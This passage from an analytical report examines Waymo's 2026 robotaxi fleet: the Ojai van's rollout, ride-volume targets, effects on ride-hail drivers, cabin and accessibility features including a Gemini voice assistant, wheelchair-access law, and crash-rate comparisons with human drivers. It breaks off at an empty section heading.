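Electrek nevertheless calls the Ojai the replacement for an "aging" Jaguar fleet, and in the long run that is probably right, because keeping both means stocking two sets of spare parts and testing new software on two generations of hardware. But many of the Jaguars have not been robotaxis for long. A car that Waymo converted in early 2026 would run until early 2031, given the five-year working life assumed in the cost estimates above.

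The Jaguars will become a minority even if Waymo retires none of them. They would make up 46 percent of the 8,000 vehicles Waymo reportedly wants by the end of 2026, and less than a fifth of the 20,000 it wants a year later.

### The fleet in figures

Waymo rarely publishes a full count, so this table combines company statements with press estimates.

| Date | Vehicles | Jaguars | Ojais in service | Weekly rides | Cities |
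|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 1,500 | 1,500 | None | Over 230,000 | 4 |
| January–February 2026 | 3,000 | Nearly all | Employee rides only | Over 450,000 | 6 metropolitan areas |
| May 2026 | About 4,000 | No figure | About 100 | No figure | No figure |
| July 2026 | About 3,900 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| August 2026 | About 4,000 | About 3,700 | About 300 | About 500,000 | About 12 |
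| September 2026 | At least 3,800 | No figure | No figure | 357,000 in California alone | 14, then 15 |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 | No figure | No figure | Over 500,000 | 15 |

The spring 2025 ride figure is Waymo's monthly total of one million, converted to a weekly rate. For early 2026, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week in a January filing and more than 400,000 in a February funding announcement (Waymo, 2026). These are both minimums, so they don't conflict, but they show how loosely the company rounds.

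*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the September count. The San Francisco area had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. These three cities, where the Ojai started, had about two-thirds of the fleet. Austin had more than 300, Atlanta and Miami more than 200 each, and Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio dozens each.

City totals differ slightly because sources draw the boundaries differently. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities on September 2, and Las Vegas became the 15th later that month. Herger's list also has 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco.

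Waymo's fleet total stayed at about 4,000 from May to October, although the company added at least 200 Ojais over the summer. The May and August figures are too rough to prove that any Jaguars left service. Taken literally, they imply that about 200 did, but rounding could easily account for a difference of that size.

### Can Waymo reach a million rides a week?

In its review of 2025, Waymo (2025) wrote that it was "on a path to hit" one million rides a week by the end of 2026. This looked achievable at the time, because weekly rides had roughly doubled between the spring of 2025 and January 2026. Growth then slowed sharply, with the reported weekly total rising from over 450,000 in January to over 500,000 in October, or about 11 percent if both minimums are close to the real numbers.

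California's more precise data show a similar slowdown. Waymo averaged 357,000 rides a week in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the previous peak of 330,400 in April, according to Hubbard.

The summer fleet averaged about 128 rides per vehicle per week, or 18 a day. At that rate, a million rides would take about 7,800 vehicles, twice as many as Waymo had in July. Busier cars would reduce the number:

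| Rides per vehicle per week | Rides per day | Vehicles needed for a million rides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 10,000 |
| 128 (summer average) | 18 | 7,800 |
| 150 | 21 | 6,700 |
| 170 | 24 | 5,900 |
| 200 | 29 | 5,000 |
| 250 | 36 | 4,000 |

Waymo's cars in California may already average close to 170 rides a week each. The company had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles in September, and dividing the state's 357,000 weekly rides by that number gives 170. The true rate was somewhat lower, because the fleet figures are minimums and leave out San Diego. Even so, Waymo seems to use its cars more heavily in its older markets than the national average suggests.

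Waymo would need 36 rides per car per day, the last row of the table, to reach a million rides with its present fleet, and that looks unrealistic. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter to provide 4.08 million rides, or about 8.2 miles per ride, including empty driving. At 36 rides a day, each car would have to cover about 290 miles and still stop for charging and cleaning.

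Expansion may also lower the average, at least for a while. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A larger area attracts new customers, but the same number of cars must travel farther between them.

As of early December 2026, there is no report that Waymo has reached the target or changed its date. Waymo will almost certainly miss the target, because rides would have had to nearly double in the last ten weeks of the year, and in late November it suspended service in the Bay Area, where it keeps almost a third of its cars.

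On Alphabet's July earnings call, Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) mentioned the Ojai but gave no weekly ride figure. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that the official figure had not changed for eight months. Its median forecast for the next official figure, due in early 2027, was 650,000 rides a week. That would be solid growth, but about a third short of the target.

### What is holding the fleet back?

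By August, Waymo had imported thousands of vans, and Electrek counted 684 finished Ojais waiting in Arizona, more than twice as many as were carrying passengers. Those vans already had their driving systems, so neither the supply of vans nor the conversion line was the immediate obstacle.

California's permit process explains at least part of the backlog. Waymo could not charge for Ojai rides in California, where it had more than half of its cars, until August 14. Giving free rides in hundreds more vans would have cost a lot for little benefit. Waymo could presumably have sent more of them to Phoenix, but that market is much smaller.

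The permit cannot explain what happened afterwards. If Waymo had put all 684 vans into service and kept its Jaguars, it would have had about 4,700 vehicles by October, but Stumpf still reported roughly 4,000. That figure may have been out of date, since the fleet in at least one San Francisco depot had changed considerably by then. If it was current, Waymo was adding vans slowly for some reason other than the permit.

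Weak demand is a plausible explanation. In the third quarter, Waymo's California cars drove 18 percent more miles than in the second but provided 3 percent fewer rides. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. An excess of cars would explain these changes, but Hubbard's other explanations could also account for them, including that Waymo had spread its cars inefficiently while freeway access was only partly restored.

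Waiting times also give little sign of a severe shortage of cars. In a comparison by The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a trade blog, customers waited an average of 5.74 minutes for a Waymo, 5.14 for a Lyft and 3.15 for an Uber. More cars would help Waymo catch up with Uber, but Waymo's average wait was already close to Lyft's.

Demand has plenty of room to grow. The USC Schaeffer Center found that only 5 percent of Los Angeles residents it surveyed had used a driverless service in the past year, compared with about 28 percent who had used one with a driver. Many were sceptical about safety. Waymo may therefore have to persuade people to try the service as well as add more vans.

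Software limits clearly reduced ridership too. California trips fell in May and June after Waymo took its cars off freeways, then rose 24 percent in September once they were allowed back. Some of that increase must have come from the larger service area and the end of the summer lull. But however many vans Waymo owns, a van that isn't allowed on freeways is a poor choice for many longer trips.

A shortage of depot space or chargers would also leave finished vans standing in Arizona, since each new van needs somewhere to park, charge and be cleaned. Nothing published about the backlog shows whether that happened.

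Money doesn't appear to limit Waymo in the short term. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, its first debt financing. The business is still far from covering its costs. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several other companies, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

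Permits best explain the August backlog. Since then, demand and restrictions on the software seem to have mattered more. Conversion would become the main constraint if Waymo seriously tried to reach 8,000 vehicles by the end of the year, because the Mesa plant's last known output was far too low for that.

### The Hyundai Ioniq 5

Waymo is preparing a second new robotaxi, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In some ways it is a more direct successor to the Jaguar than the Ojai is because, like the Jaguar, it is an electric crossover sold to ordinary drivers. It will use the same sixth-generation Waymo Driver as the Ojai.

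Newmobility.news describes Waymo's Ioniq 5s as US-built. Hyundai makes the model for the American market at its plant in Bryan County, Georgia. Stumpf reported in October that Hyundai planned to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5s for Waymo, which would be enough for most of the planned expansion.

The Ioniq 5 was still some way from carrying the public at Waymo's last update. On July 8, Waymo (2026) announced that a "growing fleet" of the cars had begun driving autonomously with a specialist on board. The next stage is normally driverless trips for employees. The Ojai took about six months to get from those trips to serving all customers in its first three cities. On the same schedule, the Ioniq 5 would not reach that point before January 2027, even if its driverless trips had started the day after the announcement.

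The wait could be longer in California, where Waymo would probably need approval for the new vehicle from both state agencies. The review of the Ojai's passenger plan alone took more than six months. Sharing a driving system should save some work, but Waymo still has to check it on a vehicle with a different shape, sensor positions and brakes.

The Ioniq 5 is Waymo's best protection against the proposed ban on Chinese-built vehicles. Hyundai is South Korean and builds the car in the United States, so the car should pass the bill's tests for where a vehicle was made and who controls its maker. It would still have to comply with the restrictions on individual Chinese components. Waymo also avoids the tariff on Chinese electric vehicles by using the Ioniq 5.

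The Ioniq 5 would only partly protect Waymo from an import ban, though. The Senate bill would stop Ojai imports from January 1, 2027, probably before the Ioniq 5 is ready for large-scale public service. Waymo could cover part of the gap with the Ojais already in the country, but it could no longer import a van designed around passengers and would have to rely on a consumer car again.

### What happens to drivers and other workers?

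The expansion creates jobs at the Mesa plant and at depots, where workers clean the cars and plug them in. Stumpf points out that a larger fleet needs more of this labour, but he doesn't estimate how many people it would employ. The drivers who lose work may not get these jobs, many of which will be in different places.

Gridwise Analytics (2026), a company that tracks ride-hail drivers' earnings, compared five robotaxi markets (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the country as a whole. Drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32 percent in those markets and by 2.56 percent nationwide. Quartz reported the decline for the last quarter of 2025.

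The difference is fairly small for an individual driver. A driver who used to complete 100 trips in a given number of hours would now complete about 95 in a robotaxi city, compared with 97 if trips there had followed the national trend. Completing fewer trips per hour usually lowers hourly earnings, but not always, because longer trips pay more.

The comparison also cannot show that Waymo caused the gap. Waymo chose large cities with busy ride-hailing markets, and drivers there may have faced more competition from one another or a weaker local economy. The Rideshare Guy reported that gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 major US metropolitan areas in 2025. Waymo served far fewer than 12 metropolitan areas that year, so something else must have reduced earnings in many of them.

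Drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to a later Gridwise analysis of that city alone (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). Part of the fall in pay may reflect shorter hours, whether drivers chose them or could not find enough work.

Los Angeles had other problems over the same period. Protests reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025, and presumably Uber's and Lyft's too. The USC Schaeffer Center also found financial strain among people in the entertainment industry, who may have cut back on rides or started driving for extra income. Only 5 percent of residents use driverless services, so Waymo could explain some of the drivers' losses, but probably not all of them.

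Gridwise's five-city data ended in December 2025, before the Ojai van carried any passengers, so the results describe the effect of a Jaguar fleet that was smaller than today's. If Waymo reaches 20,000 vehicles, the effect on drivers could be much larger, especially if the new service takes customers from Uber and Lyft instead of attracting people who would otherwise have driven themselves.

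## How well does the cabin serve riders, including disabled riders?

The Ojai is much roomier than the Jaguar, and its screens and the Waymo app help blind and deaf riders substantially. But riders can't stay in their wheelchairs during a trip. Waymo directs customers who need to do so to vans and taxis with human drivers, which in some cities they have to arrange by phone.

### From the kerb to the destination

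The app shows customers a picture of the vehicle model that is coming. The roof dome displays two letters, the customer's initials by default, in a colour the customer can choose. Customers unlock the Ojai in the app or by walking up to it, which activates a button on the door. According to Waymo's January safety plan, the car then greets them by first name.

Riders can still miss their pickup. In MediaPost's *Never Mind Peace, Give Waymo A Chance* (2026), a columnist described realising that the app was pointing to a spot inside a parking lot only after the car had pulled away. The column's summary does not identify the vehicle, but customers use the same app for both models. Riders struggling to reach a car can ask Waymo's Rider Support to delay its departure.

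The sliding doors open onto a low step and a completely flat floor. The doors can't swing into a passing cyclist, but a rider could still step out in front of one, so the car gives a visual and spoken warning if it detects somebody approaching the door.

The cabin has cup holders, charging ports and three screens. A photograph in Times of San Diego (2026) shows one screen on the dashboard, and Waymo describes another for the right rear seat. Riders use the screens to start the trip, lock the doors, adjust the temperature, turn on the cabin lights and choose music. They can connect a Spotify or YouTube Music Premium account or pick an iHeartRadio station.

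The screens change depending on where riders sit. If one rider takes the right rear seat, the screen there shows the full controls, while the other two show basic trip information or what is playing. A setting called Calm Mode dims the screen and shows only minimal trip details.

Riders can change the destination during the trip or press "Pull over" to end it early. The car may not stop at once because it first looks for a safe place. At the drop-off, "Pull ahead" moves the car to the next suitable spot, which is useful if it has stopped beside a puddle or a busy driveway.

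A button on the screen connects any passenger to Rider Support, even if someone else ordered the car. Waymo says staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds, at any hour. If the car detects that a rider has left a phone or wallet behind, it plays a message through its outside speakers and sends an alert to the rider's phone.

### What can the Gemini assistant do?

In July 2026, Waymo announced a voice assistant for the Ojai based on Google's Gemini. It became available to the public with the August opening, and the Jaguars don't have it. The assistant is separate from the Waymo Driver, although Waymo also used Gemini to train part of its driving software.

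Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) explains that a rider presses an icon on the screen and then speaks to the in-car assistant. The assistant can set the air conditioning to 65 degrees, find a nearby coffee shop, or answer questions about a monument, the trip or Waymo.

A rider can also ask Gemini to have the van pull over. Gemini has no other control over the van's movement or route. It has no access to real-time driving data, so it presumably can't explain why the van has just braked, which a nervous passenger might especially want to know. Waymo still called the assistant a beta version in July.

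In Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi*, Brad Anderson was not very impressed by the voice control, noting that adjusting the temperature by hand was never a struggle. That is true for most people, but voice control could matter more to riders who can't see the screen or have limited use of their arms. They would still have to find and press the icon first.

### What does Waymo record in the cabin?

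Waymo says in its safety plan that it uses the cameras inside its cars, "among other things", to check that a car is clean, find lost property, help in an emergency, enforce the rules for riders and improve "products and services". The last use is broad enough to cover a great deal, and "among other things" means the list is not complete.

Staff can see into the cabin during a trip. Under Waymo's plan, agents call 911 if they see an apparent medical emergency, or end the trip if they see a possible crime. Waymo also told California regulators that it uses in-vehicle detection to identify children travelling alone, according to Huneycutt.

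Jennifer Vigil of Times of San Diego saw a benefit in this monitoring. When she stayed in the van for a few minutes after an August press ride, talking to her Waymo host, a person asked over the speakers if everything was all right. She called the check a "first-rate feature", particularly for women.

Waymo says its Gemini assistant stays inactive until a rider chooses to use it, but this does not apply to the cameras. In its July post, Waymo did not explain what records of riders' questions it or Google keeps. It described the cameras without giving a time limit for keeping video or mentioning sound. Every contact with Rider Support creates a written case record. Riders can therefore expect less privacy than in their own car, even though there is no driver to overhear them.

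### What reviewers liked and disliked

The cabin's space drew the most praise. For *Waymo Launches Spacious Ojai Robotaxi in Major Cities. We Tested It* (Lee and Jetha, 2026), two Business Insider reporters took six suitcases on a San Francisco test ride shortly before the May announcement. They reported that two large cases and two carry-ons fitted in the luggage area, and that the other two carry-ons went in the passenger row without crowding the three people on board. Three bags had been hard to fit in the Jaguar's luggage area. The reporters also estimated that the Ojai had about a foot more rear legroom than the Jaguar.

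But they never reached their destination. A Waymo spokesperson first entered the wrong address, and the van then paused twice to contact support. Waymo said the software had been confirming its reading of the surroundings. Lee and Jetha were also disappointed that such a large van carries only four people. A spokesperson had told Business Insider that Waymo might one day remove the steering wheel to make room for a fifth.

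Vigil found her San Diego ride smooth. The van stopped when she fumbled with her seat belt and waited until she had fastened it. It also braked quickly when a man stepped into a crosswalk, but didn't jolt her.

The harshest review, TravelSort's *Waymo Ojai*, came from a customer who had expected a Jaguar and complained of scratchy seats, a front seat that reclined less than the Jaguar's, tinny speakers and jerky movement. The reviewer, who is prone to motion sickness, felt every bump on San Francisco's streets and could not work during the trip as usual. Lee and Jetha, by contrast, recommended the van to people who use Waymo as a mobile office.

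The evidence for the extra space is good because reporters tested it with luggage. The evidence on comfort is weaker, since both press rides had a Waymo representative on board and TravelSort's review describes one person's single trip on bad roads. Waymo may have deliberately given up some comfort in the seat material to make it easier to clean, as In Business Phoenix's *Phoenix Riders to Get Early Access to Waymo's Newest Autonomous Vehicle* lists an easier-to-clean interior among the van's improvements. The new seats in October's silver version might fix the upholstery, but they won't change the suspension.

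### Blind riders

A blind customer must first find the car without a driver to call out to them. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes walking directions that use sound and vibration as well as a map. When the car is waiting, the customer can make it chime or honk and walk towards the sound. Support agents can also look through the car's cameras and guide the customer by phone. The app can give walking directions after the drop-off too, which helps when the car stops some distance from the entrance.

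Another setting reduces walking by making the car more likely to stop on the customer's side of the street. The car may take longer to arrive, and the customer may still have to walk for a few minutes.

Riders can choose how much information the car gives them. On the most detailed setting, the car narrates the trip and can explain, for example, why it is giving way. This partly makes up for Gemini's lack of driving data.

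The Ojai also has braille labels, though Waymo did not say in its launch post which controls have them. The company advertises "screen-reader compatibility" for the van, meaning it works with software that reads a display aloud. Waymo regularly tests its phone app with the screen readers on Android phones and iPhones. It is less clear whether the van's own touchscreens can read out their menus. For some tasks, a blind rider can use the app instead, which also has the "Pull over" button and a way to contact support.

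Drivers have long refused rides to people with guide dogs, a problem the Ojai removes by having no driver. The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber over such refusals in 2014, and the two sides settled in 2016. When the settlement's monitoring period ended in 2020, the court found that Uber had reduced discriminatory incidents "albeit only slightly", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026). Waymo accepts service animals without notice or paperwork.

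### Deaf riders

The car's screens show the text of any spoken trip update, and they display a message before Rider Support calls. Deaf riders can also contact support by chat or email. Warnings about seat belts and approaching cyclists can be visual as well as audible.

The app's 911 button may be useless to deaf riders because it places a phone call. They could instead alert Waymo through the screen or by chat, and its staff would call 911. That adds a step, but the staff already know where the car is.

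### Riders with limited mobility

The low step, wide doorway and flat floor should help people who can walk a little or move from a wheelchair to a seat. The van also has grab bars and a handle built into a seat for support while getting in and out. Waymo's launch post does not include the step's height, so it is hard to tell who could manage it. No published review comes from a rider who needs these features.

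A folded wheelchair would probably fit, judging by Lee and Jetha's luggage test, but a person travelling alone in an Ojai has no driver to help lift it in. On ordinary ride-hailing trips, the driver often does this. Under a 2020 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Lyft requires its drivers to help stow folding wheelchairs unless they are physically unable to.

Waymo lets people with other mobility needs order its human-driven wheelchair vans. A customer who can sit in an ordinary seat but can't lift a wheelchair could use one, though the ride would not be driverless.

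### What does Waymo offer wheelchair users?

A wheelchair-accessible vehicle is one that a person can enter and ride in without leaving their wheelchair. Waymo has none in its driverless fleet. Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* lists these alternatives, all with human drivers:

| City | How to get a wheelchair-accessible ride |
|---|---|
| San Francisco and Los Angeles | Turn on a setting in the Waymo app and order the trip there |
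| Phoenix | Phone Waymo's support staff, who order a vehicle |
| Las Vegas | Phone one of three local taxi companies |

The drivers help passengers get in and out and secure their wheelchairs. The page lists no arrangement for Denver, San Diego or Tampa, where the driverless service opened in September. It also gives no prices or waiting times.

Trips outside Waymo's service can be expensive for wheelchair users, as Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York, found when planning a trip to Las Vegas. She can't move from her 388-pound power wheelchair to another seat. Girnus (2026), in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*, reported that one private company quoted her $373 each way between the Las Vegas airport and the Strip, or $746 round trip. Another quoted $254 one way but could not carry a wheelchair over 300 pounds. Brickl and her husband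 booked a different hotel with a $1,000 "VIP arrival" package and relied on the hotel to find a suitable vehicle.

These quotes were for one traveller with an unusually heavy wheelchair, so they don't show what a typical accessible ride costs. But they illustrate why the name of a taxi company may not be enough for a passenger, who also needs to know whether its vans can take the wheelchair's weight and size.

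### What would a wheelchair-accessible Ojai need?

The Ojai has a wide doorway and a flat floor, but a wheelchair user would need a ramp to get in. If the floor were 12 inches above the road and the ramp rose one inch for every six inches of length, the ramp would have to extend about six feet from the van. A three-foot ramp would be enough at a six-inch kerb, but cars can't always stop beside a kerb.

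The usual way to shorten the ramp is to lower the floor, but an electric car's battery is normally under the floor. Fitzgerald (2026) noted in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* that such batteries get in the way of ramps. Moving the battery or making it thinner could reduce the van's range or take space from the cabin.

The ramp must also be strong, because Brickl's wheelchair and a 170-pound passenger would together weigh 558 pounds. Inside, the wheelchair needs room to turn and park, which would probably mean removing or folding at least one seat.

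Once aboard, a wheelchair needs a restraint fixed to the van's structure. In a crash that slowed the van at 20 times the force of gravity, a 388-pound wheelchair would pull on its restraint with a force of 7,760 pounds. The passenger would need a separate belt. In a conventional accessible van, the driver usually attaches the straps. A driverless van would need an attendant or a device that locks the wheelchair automatically. Its software would also have to confirm that the wheelchair was secure before the van moved, and leave space for the ramp at every stop.

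None of this is impossible, but adding it to a finished Ojai would be much harder than including it from the start.

### Who advised Waymo, and what do its critics want?

In 2022 Waymo set up an Accessibility Network to get advice from disability organisations. It says it works with groups including the National Federation of the Blind, San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, the Braille Institute, the Epilepsy Foundation, Easterseals Southern California and the Northern California Spinal Cord Injury Foundation. Waymo credits "community partners" with helping to shape the Ojai but does not say which groups advised on the van or what they recommended.

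Blindness groups have supported Waymo most visibly. LightHouse, the Foundation Fighting Blindness and the National Federation of the Blind of California wrote to California's regulators in favour of the application that covered the Ojai. No spinal-injury or wheelchair users' organisation was among the 29 initial supporters. That doesn't mean they opposed it, but it fits the fact that many wheelchair users can't ride in the van, whereas blind people can.

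Brickl argues that Waymo uses words such as "accessibility" in its marketing while excluding people like her. She also fears that robotaxis will take business from the few services that do carry heavy wheelchairs. That is plausible but hard to test, because there is no public count of the accessible taxis lost in Waymo's cities.

On August 26, Brickl asked the Nevada Transportation Authority to reconsider its recent approval of up to 1,000 Waymo cars in the Las Vegas area. She wanted the authority to halt the launch until Waymo explained how it would serve wheelchair users. The authority replied that someone who was not a party to the case could challenge the decision only in court. Fitzgerald disputed this, writing that Nevada law allows petitions within 15 days of a decision. Waymo opened its Las Vegas service on September 14.

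Fitzgerald wrote that Nevada's accessibility rule requires companies to provide accessible vehicles on request, but the rule as Girnus quoted it is weaker. A company without an accessible vehicle must direct the passenger to an alternative provider "if available". The three taxi phone numbers on Waymo's help page probably satisfy the wording of that rule. They also partly answer Brickl's question about where Waymo would send people, but they don't show whether those taxis can carry her wheelchair.

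Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's requirements and was considering how to go beyond them. In July, a spokesperson told a District of Columbia Council committee that the company had not found an electric vehicle that was both fully wheelchair-accessible and suited to its technology.

That defence is reasonable for the Jaguar, an existing consumer car, but weaker for the Ojai. Waymo helped plan the van from the beginning and could have made wheelchair access a requirement. It may have had good reasons not to, such as cost, battery space or the difficulty of securing a wheelchair without a driver, but it hasn't explained the decision in detail.

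### What does the Americans with Disabilities Act require?

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal disability rights law, bans discrimination by private companies whose main business is transporting people. Uber and Lyft have argued that they are technology companies that only connect drivers with passengers, but courts have largely rejected this. Waymo would find that argument even harder to make, because it runs the cars itself.

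A company covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) may not refuse service to disabled people, give them unequal service or charge them extra because of a disability. It must also make reasonable changes to its policies, unless the changes would fundamentally alter the service. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the ADA does not require any company to buy accessible automobiles.

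Waymo's accessibility obligations for the Ojai depend on whether it counts as an automobile or a van. Under the federal rules for taxi services, a company that buys a new van with fewer than eight seats must make it accessible or show that disabled passengers get equivalent service overall, including similar fares, response times and hours. It is unclear whether regulators would treat the Ojai as a van. If they did, Waymo would have to show that its human-driven alternatives were as good as its driverless service. That would be difficult in Las Vegas, where the company only gives people phone numbers.

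Wheelchair users have had little success suing Uber and Lyft. Several cases survived the companies' early attempts to have them dismissed, and some of those ended in settlements. But the Congressional Research Service found three cases that went to trial, and the companies won all of them. The courts decided that the proposed changes would cost too much for the improvement they would likely bring. One court blamed the shortage of accessible vehicles on a lack of interested drivers, not on company policy. Waymo would find that argument harder to make, because it chooses and buys its own fleet.

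In the main federal case of 2025 and 2026, *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, the Department of Justice accuses Uber of routinely refusing people with service animals or folding wheelchairs and of imposing improper charges. The department sued in September 2025, and on March 5, 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case. Much of it concerns drivers' conduct, so a ruling against Uber would affect Waymo only indirectly. It could still help define how much assistance a ride-hailing company must provide, which matters when there is no driver to lift a wheelchair.

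### What does California require?

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) required the safety measures in Waymo's plan for the Ojai to also work for disabled riders, but this requirement doesn't oblige Waymo to have a car that a wheelchair can enter.

Streetsblog California criticised the commission for leaving accessible service largely to the companies' discretion, and warned that inaccessible designs could become entrenched without specific standards. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund had published a checklist that included ramps, accessible door handles and usable apps. The Ojai meets part of the checklist but has no ramp.

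The state's rules for Uber and Lyft are more specific about wheelchairs. State law calls for a response-time standard that covers 80 percent of the accessible trips customers request. Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* (2022) describes a dispute over how the commission applied that standard. When deciding whether a company qualified for an exemption, the commission counted only completed trips. For example, if 100 people request a ride, 50 get one and 45 of those rides arrive on time, the company scores 90 percent on completed trips but only 45 percent on requests.

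California's wheelchair programme applies to "transportation network companies", the state's legal term for businesses such as Uber and Lyft. Huneycutt explained that California does not classify driverless services this way. Waymo therefore appears to fall outside the programme and to have no equivalent state target for how quickly its accessible vans must arrive.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ended its rulemaking on wheelchair access for Uber and Lyft in January 2026 (*Decision Closing Proceeding*, 2026), though it may open another. The CPUC says it has also approved $15.4 million for accessible on-demand transport across the state in 2026–27. This money goes to local transport providers and could increase the supply of accessible vans, but it won't make the Ojai accessible.

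A separate rulemaking covers driverless services. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, would require a company adding a new type of vehicle to submit an updated safety plan and tell passengers about the vehicle. It would postpone larger policy changes for purpose-built robotaxis, and its requirements for new vehicles don't include wheelchair access. The commission could vote on it as early as October 8. If the commission adopts the proposal unchanged, Waymo could still keep adding Ojais that wheelchair users can't enter without leaving their wheelchairs.

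## Does Waymo's safety record carry over to the Ojai?

Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Nearly all of those miles were in Jaguars. The record is a good reason to expect the Ojai to be safer than the average human driver, but a weaker reason to expect it to be as safe as the Jaguar. Waymo has not published a crash rate for the Ojai, although the vans have probably covered enough miles for a first estimate.

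### The latest figures

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79–85% |
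| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85–99% |

The counts are approximate because they were calculated from Waymo's percentages. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

The largest reduction in vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 against an expected 404. There were 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists. The smallest reduction was in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

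The latest peer-reviewed comparison is older and smaller. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo cited its result of 79 percent fewer injury crashes in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). An earlier Waymo study found an 80 percent reduction over 7.1 million miles, so the figure has barely changed as the mileage has grown.

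### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports it must send to NHTSA. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone inside or outside its car was reportedly hurt. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, but companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment.

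The human figures come from police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the total, so both cars must count as crashed. Counting that collision once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo then adjusts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this step, Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

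The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a quiet district and six in a busy one. Their average is three if they do three-quarters of their driving in the quiet district, but if Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the busy district, the fair benchmark is five. Waymo makes this adjustment using small areas of each city.

### A worked example from an independent study

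The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crashes from 2021 to 2024. They removed minor crashes from the robotaxi side instead of adding unreported ones to the human side. To do this, they read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

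That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos, including doubtful cases. The calculation is then short:

- **Waymo:** 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles.
- **Human drivers:** 901,525 crashed vehicles ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles.
- **Ratio:** 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68 percent fewer crashes for Waymo.

Even if Waymo's underlying crash rate stayed the same, another 50 million miles would probably not produce exactly 64 crashes. A Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 49.3 to 81.7 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. The whole interval is far below the human rate, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Teoh and colleagues put the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate between 0.25 and 0.40, which means 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes.

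The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

### Why fatal crashes need far more miles

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles and an injury crash about once every 660,000 miles. A study therefore needs about 68 times as many miles to observe a given number of fatal crashes as it does to observe the same number of injury crashes.

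At that human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo could show a statistically significant reduction only if it had been involved in no more than one. To have an 80 percent chance of showing a significant reduction, it would need roughly 330 million miles if its true rate were 80 percent below the human rate, and more than a billion if it were 50 percent below.

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate fatality result, so it includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category. It has simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they can't replace road data.

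### How strong are the criticisms?

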